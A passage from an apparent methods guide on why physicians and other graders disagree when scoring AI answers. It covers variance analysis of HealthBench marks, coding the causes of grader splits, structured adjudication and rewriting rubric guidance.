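Physicians can agree more closely on other material. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians grade the same AI answers to 200 questions without joint training. Their average pairwise agreement was 84%, with an average kappa of .61. But these questions came from students' flashcards, each with one gap to fill, and the physicians could see the expected answer. HealthBench's physicians judged free-form advice to people whose circumstances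 they often knew little about.

### How much the physicians and the criteria explain

Borgohain and Mariathas first split the variance in the marks by source. The physician's identity explained 2.4%, the criterion explained 15.8%, and neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

The 2.4% measures level noise, meaning differences in leniency between physicians. It corresponds to a small spread, with a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points, so roughly two thirds of the 186 physicians had an underlying pass rate within seven points of the average.

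The leftover 81.8% includes real differences in quality between answers as well as disagreement, because the statistical model has no term for the answer. Those differences make marks vary even when physicians agree.

The disagreement rate gives a rough way to separate the two. When two people mark pass or fail, the variance within a case is half their disagreement rate, so here the variance is 0.11. The total variance is 0.181, so disagreement accounts for about 61% of it. Differences in leniency account for 2.4 of those 61 percentage points, or 4% of the disagreement.

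Some of the criterion's 15.8% may be disagreement as well. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for physicians who apply a particular criterion more strictly or leniently than others do, that term took about half of the criterion's share and left the 81.8% unchanged. They acknowledge that a different model, with fully crossed effects for physicians and criteria, would have been more appropriate, so the even split is uncertain. Taken at face value, it gives these estimates:

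| Part of a mark | Share of the variance in marks | Share of the disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Physician's leniency | 2.4% | 4% |
| Physician's own standard for a criterion | about 8% | about 13% |
| Difficulty of the criterion | about 8% | none |
| Quality of the answer | about 31% | none |
| Case-specific disagreement and slips | about 51% | about 83% |

Even on these figures, more than four fifths of the disagreement comes from something other than a physician's steady habits.

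Borgohain and Mariathas then asked whether physicians disagreed more often on some criteria than on others. Differences between criteria explained 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on how they measured it. This is the more useful figure for judging the guidance because it leaves out how hard each criterion is to meet.

A share of 4% is compatible with large differences between criteria. It implies that their rates of disagreement have a standard deviation of about eight percentage points, so a fairly clear criterion might split physicians on 14% of cases and a fairly troublesome one on 31%. The share is small because physicians agree on most cases even under the troublesome criterion, so knowing the criterion doesn't help much in predicting which cases will split them.

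Rewriting the worst criteria could therefore still be worthwhile, though there is little direct evidence. Han and Kim rewrote five of the 34 criteria and found no detectable change in agreement among AI graders, but those five applied to only 15% of the items.

The figure also can't show a fault that all the criteria share. HealthBench's physicians had to choose between "met" and "not met", with no option for an answer that partly meets a criterion. If the lack of a middle option caused disputes equally under every criterion, the criterion would explain none of the variance in disagreement, even though the form had caused them.

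### Outliers, specialties and borderline answers

A few bad graders could have caused much of the disagreement without affecting the overall figures for leniency, so Borgohain and Mariathas tested this by removing the votes of seven physicians they had identified as statistical outliers. The rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. This makes it unlikely that a handful of people were responsible, but it is little evidence for or against a milder problem across the whole panel, since the seven physicians are less than 4% of it.

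Physicians were also no more likely to agree when they graded questions in their own specialty. This was a weak test because the data don't record anyone's specialty. Borgohain and Mariathas had a language model assign each question to one of 26 specialties, then assumed that a physician's specialty was the most common one among the questions they graded. On average, that specialty made up only 42% of a physician's grading, so the guess must often have been wrong, and the test could easily have missed a real benefit of matching physicians to questions.

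The subject of the question made little difference to how often physicians disagreed. They split on 20.8% of cases in family medicine, 24.1% in emergency medicine and 25.0% in ophthalmology. The rate varied somewhat across the 26 specialties as a whole, but none of the 300 pairwise comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing.

Vague wording had a detectable but small effect. Physicians disagreed more often under criteria that required a value judgment than under those that required a fact or a procedure. The wording of the criterion, its length and the length of the answer together explained only about 1.2% of the disagreement. Three language models classified the criteria and often differed over which ones required a value judgment, and this inconsistency may have hidden part of the effect.

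These features were also poor at predicting disputes. Given one case that split the physicians and one that didn't, a statistical model using the wording, the lengths and the number of graders would correctly pick the disputed case 58% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. A model that used a numerical representation of the full text did no better than chance. Neither model would be much help to testers who want to save money by having a second expert grade only the cases likely to cause disputes.

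Disagreement was more closely related to the quality of the answer. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the average share of passes and found that physicians disagreed most on answers of middling quality. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases in the lowest band, where fewer than half the marks were passes, and on only 1.9% in the highest, where more than 94% were. Part of this is arithmetic, because physicians can't disagree on an answer they all pass. When Borgohain and Mariathas left each case out of its own quality measure, the pattern remained but explained only 3.0% of the disagreement.

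When physicians can give only two marks, a split between two who both think an answer is borderline looks the same as a split between one who thinks it excellent and one who thinks it dangerous.

### Missing information and uncertain medicine

The clearest clue to a cause comes from a separate set of labels. Groups of physicians had already classified some of HealthBench's questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved. In some, a better question would have reduced the uncertainty, because context was missing or the wording was ambiguous. In others, the question was clear but medicine itself has no settled answer. A third group involved neither kind. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these labels to 8,526 of the graded cases:

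| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Context is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the rate of disagreement, while uncertainty in the medicine itself made no detectable difference. In another set of labels, covering 3,230 cases, physicians also disagreed more often when the question didn't give enough context (35.3% of cases) than when it did (25.8%).

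Doctors may have agreed so well about unsettled medicine because they weren't judging the medicine itself. The three groups in the table have a combined disagreement rate of 19.2%, which is exactly the rate for the hedging theme, the lowest of the seven. The labelled cases therefore probably all come from that theme, which mainly concerns how well an answer handles uncertainty. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer should admit the evidence is mixed, and that it did. The 13.4% rate may be much too low for a test that asks them which treatment is best.

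When context is missing, physicians may picture different patients. If a user mentions a headache but won't say more, a physician who pictures a tired student may accept general reassurance, while one who pictures an older person with a sudden, severe headache may want the answer to mention emergency care.

Borgohain and Mariathas note that the labels explain only 3.4% of the disagreement, and conclude that most of the limit on agreement is structural. The labels may matter more than that percentage suggests. If better questions lowered disagreement in the third group from 28.0% to 13.2%, the rate across all 8,526 cases would fall from 19.2% to about 13.3%, which would remove nearly a third of the disputes but leave most of them. The explained share is low for the same reason as with the criteria: graders agree on most cases in the third group, so the label is a poor predictor of whether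 they will disagree on any single one.

That projection also assumes that missing information caused the extra disagreement. Nobody took the same questions, added the missing details and had physicians grade the answers again. The groups may differ in other ways. For example, each criterion is linked to particular themes and categories of question, so physicians grading answers to incomplete questions may have applied different criteria, and the comparison doesn't adjust for that. AI systems may also give more borderline answers to incomplete questions, which would split physicians more often whatever they assumed about the patient.

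An experiment outside medicine offers some support for a causal link. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), members of the public compared pairs of AI answers to vague requests, such as one for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland. Some also saw details like the traveller's budget. With these details, the share of judgments that matched the majority rose by 2.7 to 5.3 percentage points in three comparisons of AI systems, though none of the increases was statistically significant on its own. When the AI systems had also seen the details before answering, the increases were 3.0 to 8.7 points, and the largest was significant. Context probably helps people agree, but these gains are much smaller than the physicians' 15-point gap. Experts may benefit more from context than laypeople, or part of the physicians' gap may have another cause.

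### Carelessness and the limits of two graders

The 2.4% for physician identity doesn't show that the graders were careful. If the physicians agreed about everything but each made random mistakes on 12.6% of marks, they would disagree on 22% of cases, which is as much as HealthBench's physicians disagreed, and physician identity would still explain none of the disagreement.

The contrast between types of question makes this extreme case unlikely. If slips are equally common on all questions, they can't cause more than the 13.2% disagreement found on questions with no uncertainty. At most about 7% of marks would then be slips, and at least half of the 28.0% disagreement would have other causes. These limits don't hold if physicians make more slips on incomplete questions, which is possible because those questions take more thought.

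No physician graded the same case twice, which would have been the only way to measure how common slips were. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that inconsistency within each physician could account for 20% to 40% of the leftover variance. This is a guess based on a different task, in which pathologists looked at the same biopsies twice. They consider a repeat test of physicians the most urgent next step.

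The data are also limited because exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of the cases. Nearly every dispute is one against one, so a reader cannot tell a lone dissenter from an evenly divided profession. Philipp and colleagues also assigned two physicians to most of their questions, but they added a third when the first two disagreed, which produced a majority for 92% of the disputed answers.

Differences in leniency can matter in a small panel even when they are small on average. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench questions and had two clinicians independently judge whether 50 AI answers dealt properly with the gap. One clinician passed 52% of the answers and the other passed 70%. They disagreed on 13 answers, and the more lenient clinician gave the pass on 11 of those. The apparent safety of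 the AI systems would therefore differ by 18 percentage points depending on which clinician graded them.

Even this difference may come mainly from how the two clinicians thought an AI system should react to a visibly broken message, rather than from general leniency. On the 38 answers where the deletion had cut a word in half, the stricter clinician passed 42% and the other passed 68%. On the remaining 12, the stricter clinician passed 83% and the other passed 75%. Twelve answers are too few to be sure. If that explanation is right, raising all of the stricter clinician's marks would make some of them worse.

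### Guidance, graders or neither

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give two explanations for disagreement, poor guidance and poor grading. These are easiest to apply when one criterion or one grader stands out. In HealthBench, most of the disagreement is instead specific to particular physicians applying a particular criterion to a particular answer.

This shows where physicians disagree, but any of the usual causes could explain why. Suppose a parent gives a child's age and weight and asks for the right dose of a medicine. The AI system gives the dose and adds that it would be lower for a child with kidney disease. Under the criterion that Han and Kim reproduce, one physician might fail this answer for hinting that the parent should provide more information, while another might pass it because they read the remark as an ordinary warning. The criterion has no rule for conditional warnings, but it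 works well for most answers, so the problem wouldn't stand out in a table of averages. A sentence in the guidance on how to grade such warnings would resolve the disagreement.

The same split could have arisen because the second physician skimmed the answer and missed the remark, or because the two physicians disagree about how much a parent needs to be told. All three explanations would add to the same leftover variance, so Borgohain and Mariathas's results don't rule out either unclear guidance or poor grading. They do show that ranking physicians by strictness and criteria by their rate of disputes would have located the source of only a small part of the disagreement.

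The results also give testers a reason to check the question before blaming the physician or the criterion. Physicians disagreed about twice as often when HealthBench's questions left out context or used ambiguous wording. Retraining a physician or rewording a criterion would not supply missing details, such as the age of a patient with a headache.

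## Reading the graders' reasons and settling the cause

Patterns in the marks, such as graders splitting into the same groups each time or one grader disagreeing with the rest, narrow the possible causes of a disagreement but rarely leave only one. To find out which cause applies, someone has to read the graders' reasons for their marks.

### From a sample of splits to a code for each

A *split* is an answer that graders marked differently under the same criterion. A large test can produce thousands of splits, so testers need to sample them, and a random sample lets them estimate how common each cause is. In a sample of 40, a cause behind one split in ten has about a 99% chance of appearing at least once. The estimates will still be rough: if 16 of the 40 splits have the same cause, the 95% confidence interval for its share runs from 26% to 55%. Testers can also read splits that involve a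 criterion or grader they suspect, but they should count these separately.

The person who reads the graders' reasons, here called the coder, should know the subject and should not have graded any of the answers. Testers should hide the graders' names and marks from the coder. A coder who has twice caught a grader skimming will expect that grader to skim again. Labelling the graders with new letters for each disagreement prevents this. A coder who knows that two graders passed an answer and one failed it may look for the dissenter's mistake. This is harder to prevent, because a written reason often reveals the mark.

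For each mark, the coder needs to know which words of the guidance and which passage of the answer the grader relied on. If the grading form didn't collect this, testers have to ask the graders afterwards. They should ask about some undisputed answers too, so that the request doesn't reveal which marks are in dispute. For example, Akarajaradwong and colleagues released data that include 1,164 comments from the Thai bar examiners, each attached to a particular passage of an essay.

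The coder then assigns one cause to each split:

| Code | When it applies | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance silent | Nothing in the guidance covers the feature of the answer that divided the graders | Guidance |
| Guidance read two ways | The graders rely on the same words but take them to mean different things | Guidance |
| Question underspecified | The graders assumed different facts about the person asking or their situation | Question |
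| Passage overlooked | A grader's reason ignores or denies something that the answer contains | Grader |
| Factual error by a grader | A grader's reason depends on a false belief about the subject | Grader |
| Personal standard | The guidance settles the point, but a grader applied a different requirement | Grader |
| Defensible difference | The graders understood everything alike and weighed the merits differently, on grounds their profession accepts | Nobody |

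When two codes seem to fit, identifying the smallest change that would have made the marks agree can help decide between them. The question was underspecified if naming the plant's species would have been enough, whereas the guidance was at fault if adding one sentence to it would have resolved the disagreement.

Whether a grader is blamed depends on whether the guidance covered the point in dispute, so this needs careful checking. If the guidance has no rule, every grader has to supply one, and doing so doesn't count as using a "personal standard". That label applies only when the guidance already settled the matter and the grader marked by something else.

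Coders can easily overuse "defensible difference" for splits they find hard. They should therefore have to name the support for each view, such as a textbook or an accepted practice, and leave the split uncoded if there is none. Some splits would still fit both "guidance silent" and "defensible difference", as in the Thai examination. If whoever wrote the guidance is entitled to settle the point, as the Bar Council is, "guidance silent" is the more useful code. If a new rule would only make graders report someone else's professional opinion, "defensible difference" is the better code.

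### One split with three possible causes

Suppose an AI system tells the owner of the yellowing houseplant, "This usually means too much water. Wait until the surface feels dry, then water as before." The guidance requires an answer to name overwatering and to tell the owner to let the soil dry out before watering again. Ana marks the answer correct because she thinks the second sentence meets the requirement about soil. Ben marks it partially correct, and the right code for the disagreement depends on the reason he wrote.

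Ben may have written, "The soil has to dry out, and a dry surface can hide wet soil underneath." Both graders relied on the same words in the guidance and the same sentence in the answer. Ana took "soil" to mean the top layer and Ben took it to mean the whole pot, so the code is "guidance read two ways".

If Ben wrote, "Gives the cause but doesn't say when to water again", the code is "passage overlooked", because the answer does say when. The coder can test this by having someone show Ben the sentence and ask whether the mark should stand. If Ben then objects that a dry surface isn't enough, the first code may have been right after all.

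Or Ben may have written, "Both points are there, but a good answer would tell the owner to check for rotten roots." That is not one of the guidance's two requirements, so the code is "personal standard". Ben could be right that the guidance ought to mention roots, but he should have flagged the omission instead of lowering the mark.

### Codes applied to AI answers

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tried to stop an Italian language model from repeating false claims by removing a signal inside the model. Annotators sorted the resulting answers into five categories. One, "no regression", was for answers that had been right all along, but annotators occasionally took it to mean that an answer had got no worse. The guidance could be read two ways, so Davide and Collovà renamed the category "already correct". They also wrote three rules to settle the remaining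 disputes.

Davide and Collovà's two human annotators, who didn't know which answers came from the altered model, agreed on the category for 68% of the answers (kappa = .54). Davide and Collovà attribute the disagreement to the rubric rather than the annotators. The misread label supports this explanation, but with only two annotators they couldn't rule out that one was drawing the category boundaries oddly.

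It is harder to prove that graders applied personal standards. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes human raters who were instructed to judge whether a response was understandable and to disregard how well formed it was. They still failed responses that contradicted themselves. No autograder matched the raters on more than 8 of the 23 cases they had failed. The raters may have replaced the criterion with their own idea of a good response, or they may have thought that a contradiction makes a response hard to understand, a second reading of the guidance. Written reasons from the raters could have shown which explanation was right.

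Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) classified disagreements on a larger scale in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*. Pairs of oncologists independently answered 500 questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and disagreed on 174. A senior haematologist settled 143 of these and excluded the rest. In 56 of the 143, the two answers were interchangeable, and in another 52 the difference had no clinical importance. Only 12 were clinically significant.

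The haematologist also read all 115 cases in which an AI system's answer differed from the experts' settled one. The system had made an error in 57. In 39, both answers were defensible from the patient's records, and in 11 the system was right and the experts were wrong. The other eight were partly correct answers and technical failures. Counting every mismatch as an error would therefore have doubled the system's error count. The true number of wrong expert answers may be higher than 11, because the haematologist who looked for them had also settled the experts' disputes.

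These categories mostly describe how much a disagreement matters, while the seven codes describe what caused it. Testers could record both to avoid rewriting guidance over disagreements that don't matter.

Coders can disagree too. When one of the oncologists reclassified 46 of the 115 cases without seeing the haematologist's decisions, kappa was .67 for the six categories and .80 after Moll and colleagues merged them into three levels of severity. Testers should likewise have a second coder independently classify part of the sample. If the coders can't reliably separate the seven codes, they can merge them into four (guidance, question, grader and opinion), which are enough to choose a repair.

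Once the codes are final, testers can restore the graders' names and count the disagreements by cause. For example, 15 of 40 disagreements might come from guidance that graders read in two ways, 12 of them under the soil criterion, and nine might come from overlooked passages, seven of which Ben missed. In that case, the guidance and Ben's grading are both at fault, and each needs its own fix. If six different graders missed the nine passages instead, and all nine were near the end of long answers, tiredness is a more likely explanation than one careless grader.

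### Resolvable and irresolvable disagreement

Reading the reasons doesn't show whether graders would still disagree after hearing each other's arguments. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied this with 316 online workers in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. Some judged whether product reviews were sarcastic, and others whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a certain place. Each worker first labelled the texts alone and highlighted the evidence. The researchers then put workers in groups of three, each with one dissenter, to discuss the text in writing under pseudonyms, though some groups shrank to two when people dropped out. After two rounds, every member privately chose a final label or declared the case "irresolvable". A disagreement counted as resolved only if everyone chose the same label.

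The workers also picked causes from a list of six: an unclear definition, missing context, contradictory evidence, an easily missed detail, a need for expertise, and personal taste. Across 308 groups, members were less likely to resolve a disagreement when more of them blamed an unclear definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. This makes sense, because a colleague can point out a missed detail but can't supply a definition that nobody wrote. But the workers chose these causes after their discussion, so some may have blamed the definition because they had failed to agree.

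Discussion also changed the workers' explanations for disagreement. For the sentences about places, 49% expected beforehand that missing context would cause disagreement, but only 24% named it as a cause afterwards. This is a good reason to have a coder assign the cause instead of asking the graders.

For the 25 sentences with known answers, discussion made individual workers' labels more accurate. Workers who simply reconsidered, or who saw how others had voted without hearing why, showed no detectable improvement. This suggests that workers improved because of the arguments rather than the vote count, though those two comparison groups were small, with 24 and 26 people.

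### Structured adjudication among medical experts

In *adjudication*, graders or a further expert examine a disagreement to settle its cause or the mark. Structured adjudication requires everyone to argue in a fixed form. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, tested this with 36 sleep technologists in twelve panels of three. Each panel classified every 30-second window of one patient's overnight recording as one of five stages of sleep. Members of the same panel disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%).

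The panel members then reviewed their splits online, one after another. Each saw the others' current classifications and any reasons given so far, with pseudonyms in place of names. To confirm or change a classification, an expert had to cite at least one of the 36 rules in the official guidelines and indicate how far the recording met each of the rule's conditions. Experts could use a comment box for anything the rules left out. After each expert had taken one turn, 1,667 of the splits (37%) remained.

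Some of these unresolved disagreements may have been resolvable. The expert who went first never had a chance to respond to the other two, so the process could end before all three had seen every argument. A disagreement could be called irresolvable only if the experts had heard each other out and still disagreed.

The best predictor of an unresolved split was disagreement over a specific feature of the recording, above all slow brain waves. The method itself produces part of this link, because experts who still choose different stages will usually cite different rules, which mention different features. But the citations show which parts of the guidelines come up repeatedly in unresolved cases. Testers could get the same information for AI answers by counting how often graders cite each phrase of the guidance in splits that remain after discussion.

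Panels whose members differed in experience had about twice the odds of disagreeing about a window. This evidence is weaker than thousands of windows would normally provide, because there were only twelve panels and each saw a different patient. Differences in how the experts had set up their screens also predicted disagreement. With AI answers, the equivalent might be one grader seeing a formatted table while another sees raw text, so it is worth checking for this before blaming a grader.

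Some splits are better resolved with more information than with discussion. Chen and Zhang (2023) sort cases by the kind of uncertainty annotators report. Cases with more disagreement go to discussion, which also produces new guidelines, while cases with more ambiguity get additional context. In expert grading, when a split is coded "question underspecified", supplying the missing facts would likewise help more than debating what they might be.

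### Collecting ambiguous examples before grading

Splits can't reveal a misreading that all the graders share. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, designed a three-stage workflow that looks for unclear instructions before anyone starts labelling:

1. **Find.** Workers read the instructions and search for examples that the instructions don't settle, giving each a short descriptive tag.
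2. **Resolve.** The person who set the task decides how to label some of these examples.
3. **Label.** Workers do the actual labelling, with the decided examples added to the instructions.

The test question was "Is there a dog in this image?", and its variants asked about fake dogs and toy dogs. Workers found problems the researchers had not foreseen. One submitted a photo of a chihuahua tagged "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the term also means a small breed. Another submitted a photo of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers realised he was a television personality known as Dog the Bounty Hunter.

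At this stage, 14 of the 15 examples from workers who could see earlier finds were valid, compared with nine of 15 from workers who searched alone, though the number of useful new ideas was almost the same (five and four). In the labelling stage, ambiguous examples improved accuracy more than randomly chosen ones. Tags alone worked better than pictures, perhaps because a tag names a whole category. Each version of the instructions had only nine workers per task, so the finer comparisons are uncertain.

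On two tasks where the intended meaning was unintuitive, the majority of nine workers gave the wrong label for more than half of the ambiguous images, even though their instructions included random examples. The workers often agreed, so a coder who read only the images they disagreed on would have missed many of these errors.

Pradhan and colleagues also separate difficult cases from ambiguous ones. Added examples helped relatively little with difficult cases, such as telling a wolf from a dog, which takes knowledge. They helped a great deal with ambiguous cases, such as whether a cartoon dog counts, which whoever set the task has to decide. Experts can be expected to handle difficult cases, but they can't tell from their expertise what the guidance writer wanted. Testers can adapt the workflow by asking each expert, before grading starts, to write one answer whose grade the guidance doesn't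 settle.

### How discussion can mislead

People who discuss a disagreement face to face may defer to a colleague's rank or confidence. When Schaekermann and colleagues tried in-person meetings before building their online system, the experts sometimes joked about each other's grading style, and the discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant person or the one who seemed most expert. Similar problems persisted over video. The online system therefore had the experts write to each other and hid everyone's identity and background.

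In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues report that three sleep technologists met in person to discuss 30 windows they had classified differently. They could declare a window irresolvable, but they agreed unanimously on all 30. The final decisions matched one technologist's original classifications with a kappa of .63, another's with .50, and the third's with .02, which is about what chance would produce.

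The third technologist may have been wrong about those windows or may have given in too easily, and we can't tell which from the figures. The decisions differed fairly often from the original majority vote (kappa .54), so the group wasn't simply siding with the majority. Still, complete unanimity is suspicious when 37% of the disagreements in the anonymous online study remained, although the two rates aren't directly comparable because the in-person group had unlimited time and discussed a small selection of windows.

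Graders may also settle on a mark halfway between their own. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a test of AI advice, has two raters discuss any pair of scores at least two points apart, and lets them agree on a third value. If one rater gave 1 and the other gave 3, a final score of 2 may be right because each had missed something, or it may be a compromise that neither believes. The procedure requires a written rationale for the final score, which helps. Testers could also require the rationale to cite the words of the guidance that support the new score. One-point differences don't trigger a discussion, but the researchers track them for systematic bias, since a rater who was always one point stricter would otherwise go unnoticed.

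A language model used to settle a disagreement between graders can consistently favour one side. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 language models mark the Thai essays. On the three contested answers, 22 of the models gave average marks in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and none reproduced the strict examiner's reading. Using any of the 22 to settle the dispute would have favoured the majority without filling the gap in the regulation.

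Finally, a panel's agreement may not carry over to other graders. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, sent 166 papers to two independent committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, as Akarajaradwong and colleagues recount. Graders who talk through their splits can develop shared, unwritten rules. New graders who receive the same guidance won't know those rules, so the old splits will return unless somebody writes them down.

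### Why agreement comes before adjudication

Testers should calculate agreement from the marks that graders gave independently, as the researchers did with the two orthopaedic surgeons. This is the relevant figure if a single expert will mark the next thousand answers, because that expert will have no other grader to discuss them with.

Davide and Collovà report their kappa from before adjudication because that figure measures how reliably people can apply the rubric, which a later consensus would hide. Akarajaradwong and colleagues went further and didn't let their examiners practise together before marking. A practice session might have led the strict examiner to mark like the other two, which would have made the gap in the regulation much harder to find.

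Adjudication can also shift the results in one direction. In the online sleep study, it significantly lowered the share of sleep that panels classified as REM, a measure that doctors use in diagnosis. The experts trusted the revised classifications more, but nobody knew the true stages, so the study can't show that the revisions were more accurate. Testers should therefore keep each grader's original mark alongside the adjudicated mark and the code, so that they can go back to the original if they later conclude that a discussion went wrong.

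## Rewriting the guidance

When a coder traces a disagreement to the guidance, someone has to rewrite it. The same flaw may also affect other questions. In *APTER* (2026), a method for training language models with expert-written criteria, experts who disagree with an autograder decide whether the answer is bad, the autograder made a mistake, the guidance for that question is flawed, or the general criterion behind that guidance is flawed. Distinguishing the last two saves work because a flaw in a general criterion affects every question that uses it.

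### Six edits

The graders' reasons usually suggest which edit to make:

| What the reasons show | Edit | Example for the houseplant |
|---|---|---|
| Graders weighed two requirements in one criterion differently | Split the criterion | Mark the cause and the watering advice separately |
| Graders looked for the same thing but wanted different amounts of it | State a threshold | The soil must be dry below the surface |
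| A grader rejected a valid answer because the guidance doesn't mention it | List acceptable alternatives | Accept repotting in dry compost |
| Graders understood the rule but drew the line in different places | Add a passing and a failing example | "Hold off for a week or two" passes, "Water once the surface feels dry" fails |
| A grader gave full marks to an answer with a serious error | Name what graders must reject | Reject a strong dose of fertiliser |
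| Graders wanted something the question never asked for | Change the question | Ask when to water the plant again |

With all six edits, the question and its guidance might read:

> The question is "The leaves of my houseplant are turning yellow. What is the most likely cause, and when should I water it again?" An answer meets the cause criterion if it blames too much water or rotten roots. It meets the advice criterion if the soil below the surface would be dry by the next watering, or if it recommends repotting in dry compost. For example, "Hold off for a week or two" passes, but "Water once the surface feels dry" fails because the soil underneath may still be wet. An answer is correct if it meets both criteria, partially correct if it meets one, and incorrect if it meets neither. An answer that recommends a strong dose of fertiliser is incorrect, whatever else it contains.

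This would have settled the gardeners' disputes, but only because somebody decided to count a fortnight's wait but not a dry surface. Just making the old sentences clearer would have left both points open.

Sometimes the guidance should be cut to cover only what the question asks. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen give the example of a question that asks only for the name of the current British prime minister. If the guidance also mentions when the prime minister took office, an autograder may mark down an answer that gives just the name.

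### Evidence on splitting criteria and adding examples

Most experiments on these edits measure how closely autograders match people. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) tested two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, on school essays and on AI answers to detailed instructions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of marks rank the answers identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

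Splitting the guidance into separate criteria had mixed results. When GPT-4o used the detailed instructions to give each answer one overall score, tau with people's overall scores was .54. When it marked a list of yes-or-no criteria in a single request, tau with people's marks on the same criteria was only .17, and it marked "yes" far too often. Marking each criterion in a separate request raised tau only to .46. Splitting worked better on the essay question with the most complicated overall guidance, where agreement with people's marks was higher on four of the five separate criteria than on the overall score.

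Graders may also let their first impression of an answer affect how they score it on every criterion. Testers could guard against this by having graders mark all the answers on one criterion before starting the next.

Splitting can also remove context that a criterion needs. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had a language model grade university chemistry answers one criterion at a time. One criterion gave two points for fully explaining a relationship, and another gave one point for partially explaining it. On the criterion for partial explanations, the model matched the human grader on only five of 32 answers, mostly because it gave credit that the human had withheld.

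Rao and Callison-Burch describe this as a known difficulty with partial credit, but splitting the full and partial criteria may have contributed. The human graders ticked "full" for 42% of students and "partial" for only 17%, so they can't have ticked "partial" for everyone who earned "full". A grader who sees only the partial criterion can't know that. Adding "tick this only if the answer does not earn full credit" would fix that part of the problem.

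Examples help more consistently, though not always. When Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o context and three marked essays (one good, one middling and one poor), its tau rose by 0.05 to 0.11 on all five criteria for one essay question. The same additions didn't help Llama on that question and significantly lowered its tau on three criteria. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a test of AI research assistants, including concrete examples in the criteria raised agreement between autograders and people by 2% to 4%.

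Huynh and colleagues suspect that the explanation attached to an example may matter more than its score. This makes sense, because a grader who knows only that "Water once the surface feels dry" fails could conclude that the answer was too short. A grader who also knows that it fails because the soil underneath may still be wet can use that reason to grade answers that don't resemble the example.

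These results are limited evidence about disagreement between experts, because Huynh and colleagues gave the edited guidance only to the autograders and compared their marks with those people had already given under the original guidance. A higher tau therefore means the autograder's marks moved closer to those people's marks. Two people using the edited guidance might not agree any better than before.

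*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) provides some evidence from human annotators, who looked for arguments with an unstated premise. The researchers revised the guidelines over four rounds of training, and alpha rose from .10 to .41. Agreement rose most sharply after they restricted the task to controversial content, which told annotators what to leave out. The annotators were also gaining practice, so the new wording can't explain the whole increase. A later review found that one annotator's work had been uneven throughout. The researchers attributed this to errors rather than genuine disagreement and left that person out of the final annotation phase.

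### A threshold for severity

The largest reported gain from written guidance comes from a study of AI systems that draft doctors' notes from recorded consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) wanted to grade details in the notes as critical, supporting or peripheral, according to how much an error would matter.

Their guidance turns these words into questions that a grader asks in order:

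1. Would the next clinician plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, the detail is critical.
2. Would the error remove a safety net or create a hidden risk? If so, the detail is also critical.
3. Would the error materially weaken the note as a medical record? If so, the detail is supporting.
4. If none of these applies, the detail is peripheral.

The guidance also gives examples of each grade. A missing drug allergy is "critical", and a missing remark that the patient lives alone is "supporting" if nothing immediate depends on it. A grader who can't decide between two grades takes the lower one.

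Two language models that graded 171 details without this guidance had a kappa of .177, barely better than chance. Two that graded 683 details with it had a kappa of .662. But Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the graders and the details changed along with the guidance.

The change of graders could have affected the comparison in either direction. The first two models were successive generations of one family, while the second two came from different families. Related models might agree more, in which case the comparison understates the benefit of the guidance. But the first pair disagreed mostly in one direction. Of 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical. If one of those models was unusually severe, a different pair might have agreed more even without the guidance. Having the second pair also grade without the guidance would have shown which explanation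 is right.

In the first comparison, the researchers had matched details by meaning across separate lists, which itself added some disagreement. When they used the guidance with that harder design, kappa was 0.50 to 0.56. This reduces the gain from 0.485 to between 0.32 and 0.38, which is still large.

Rewriting the guidance also changed the grades. On 472 details that one model family graded under both the old and new guidance, the share it called critical rose from 51% to 64%. Testers who rewrite their guidance should regrade the old answers before comparing them with new ones. Otherwise, a change in the grades could come from the new wording instead of the AI system.

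Clinicians have checked the severity guidance on a small scale. In *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of three commercial products, the physician who wrote the guidance graded 20 details without seeing the models' grades and matched the models on 14. An independent clinician matched 9 of 12 in a separate check. Every mismatch was by one grade. The two clinicians graded different material, so these checks don't show how well clinicians using the guidance would agree with each other.

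### Wording that needs the most care

Some kinds of criteria cause more disagreement than others, so testers can check those first. Rao and Callison-Burch had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, judge reports from three AI research systems against 931 yes-or-no criteria. They then sorted the criteria by keywords, with some criteria falling into more than one group:

| What the criterion asks for | Judgments | Share on which the models disagreed |
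|---|---:|---:|
| A quantity | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| A mention of something | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| An explanation | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| A comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| A list of items | 27 | 14.8% |
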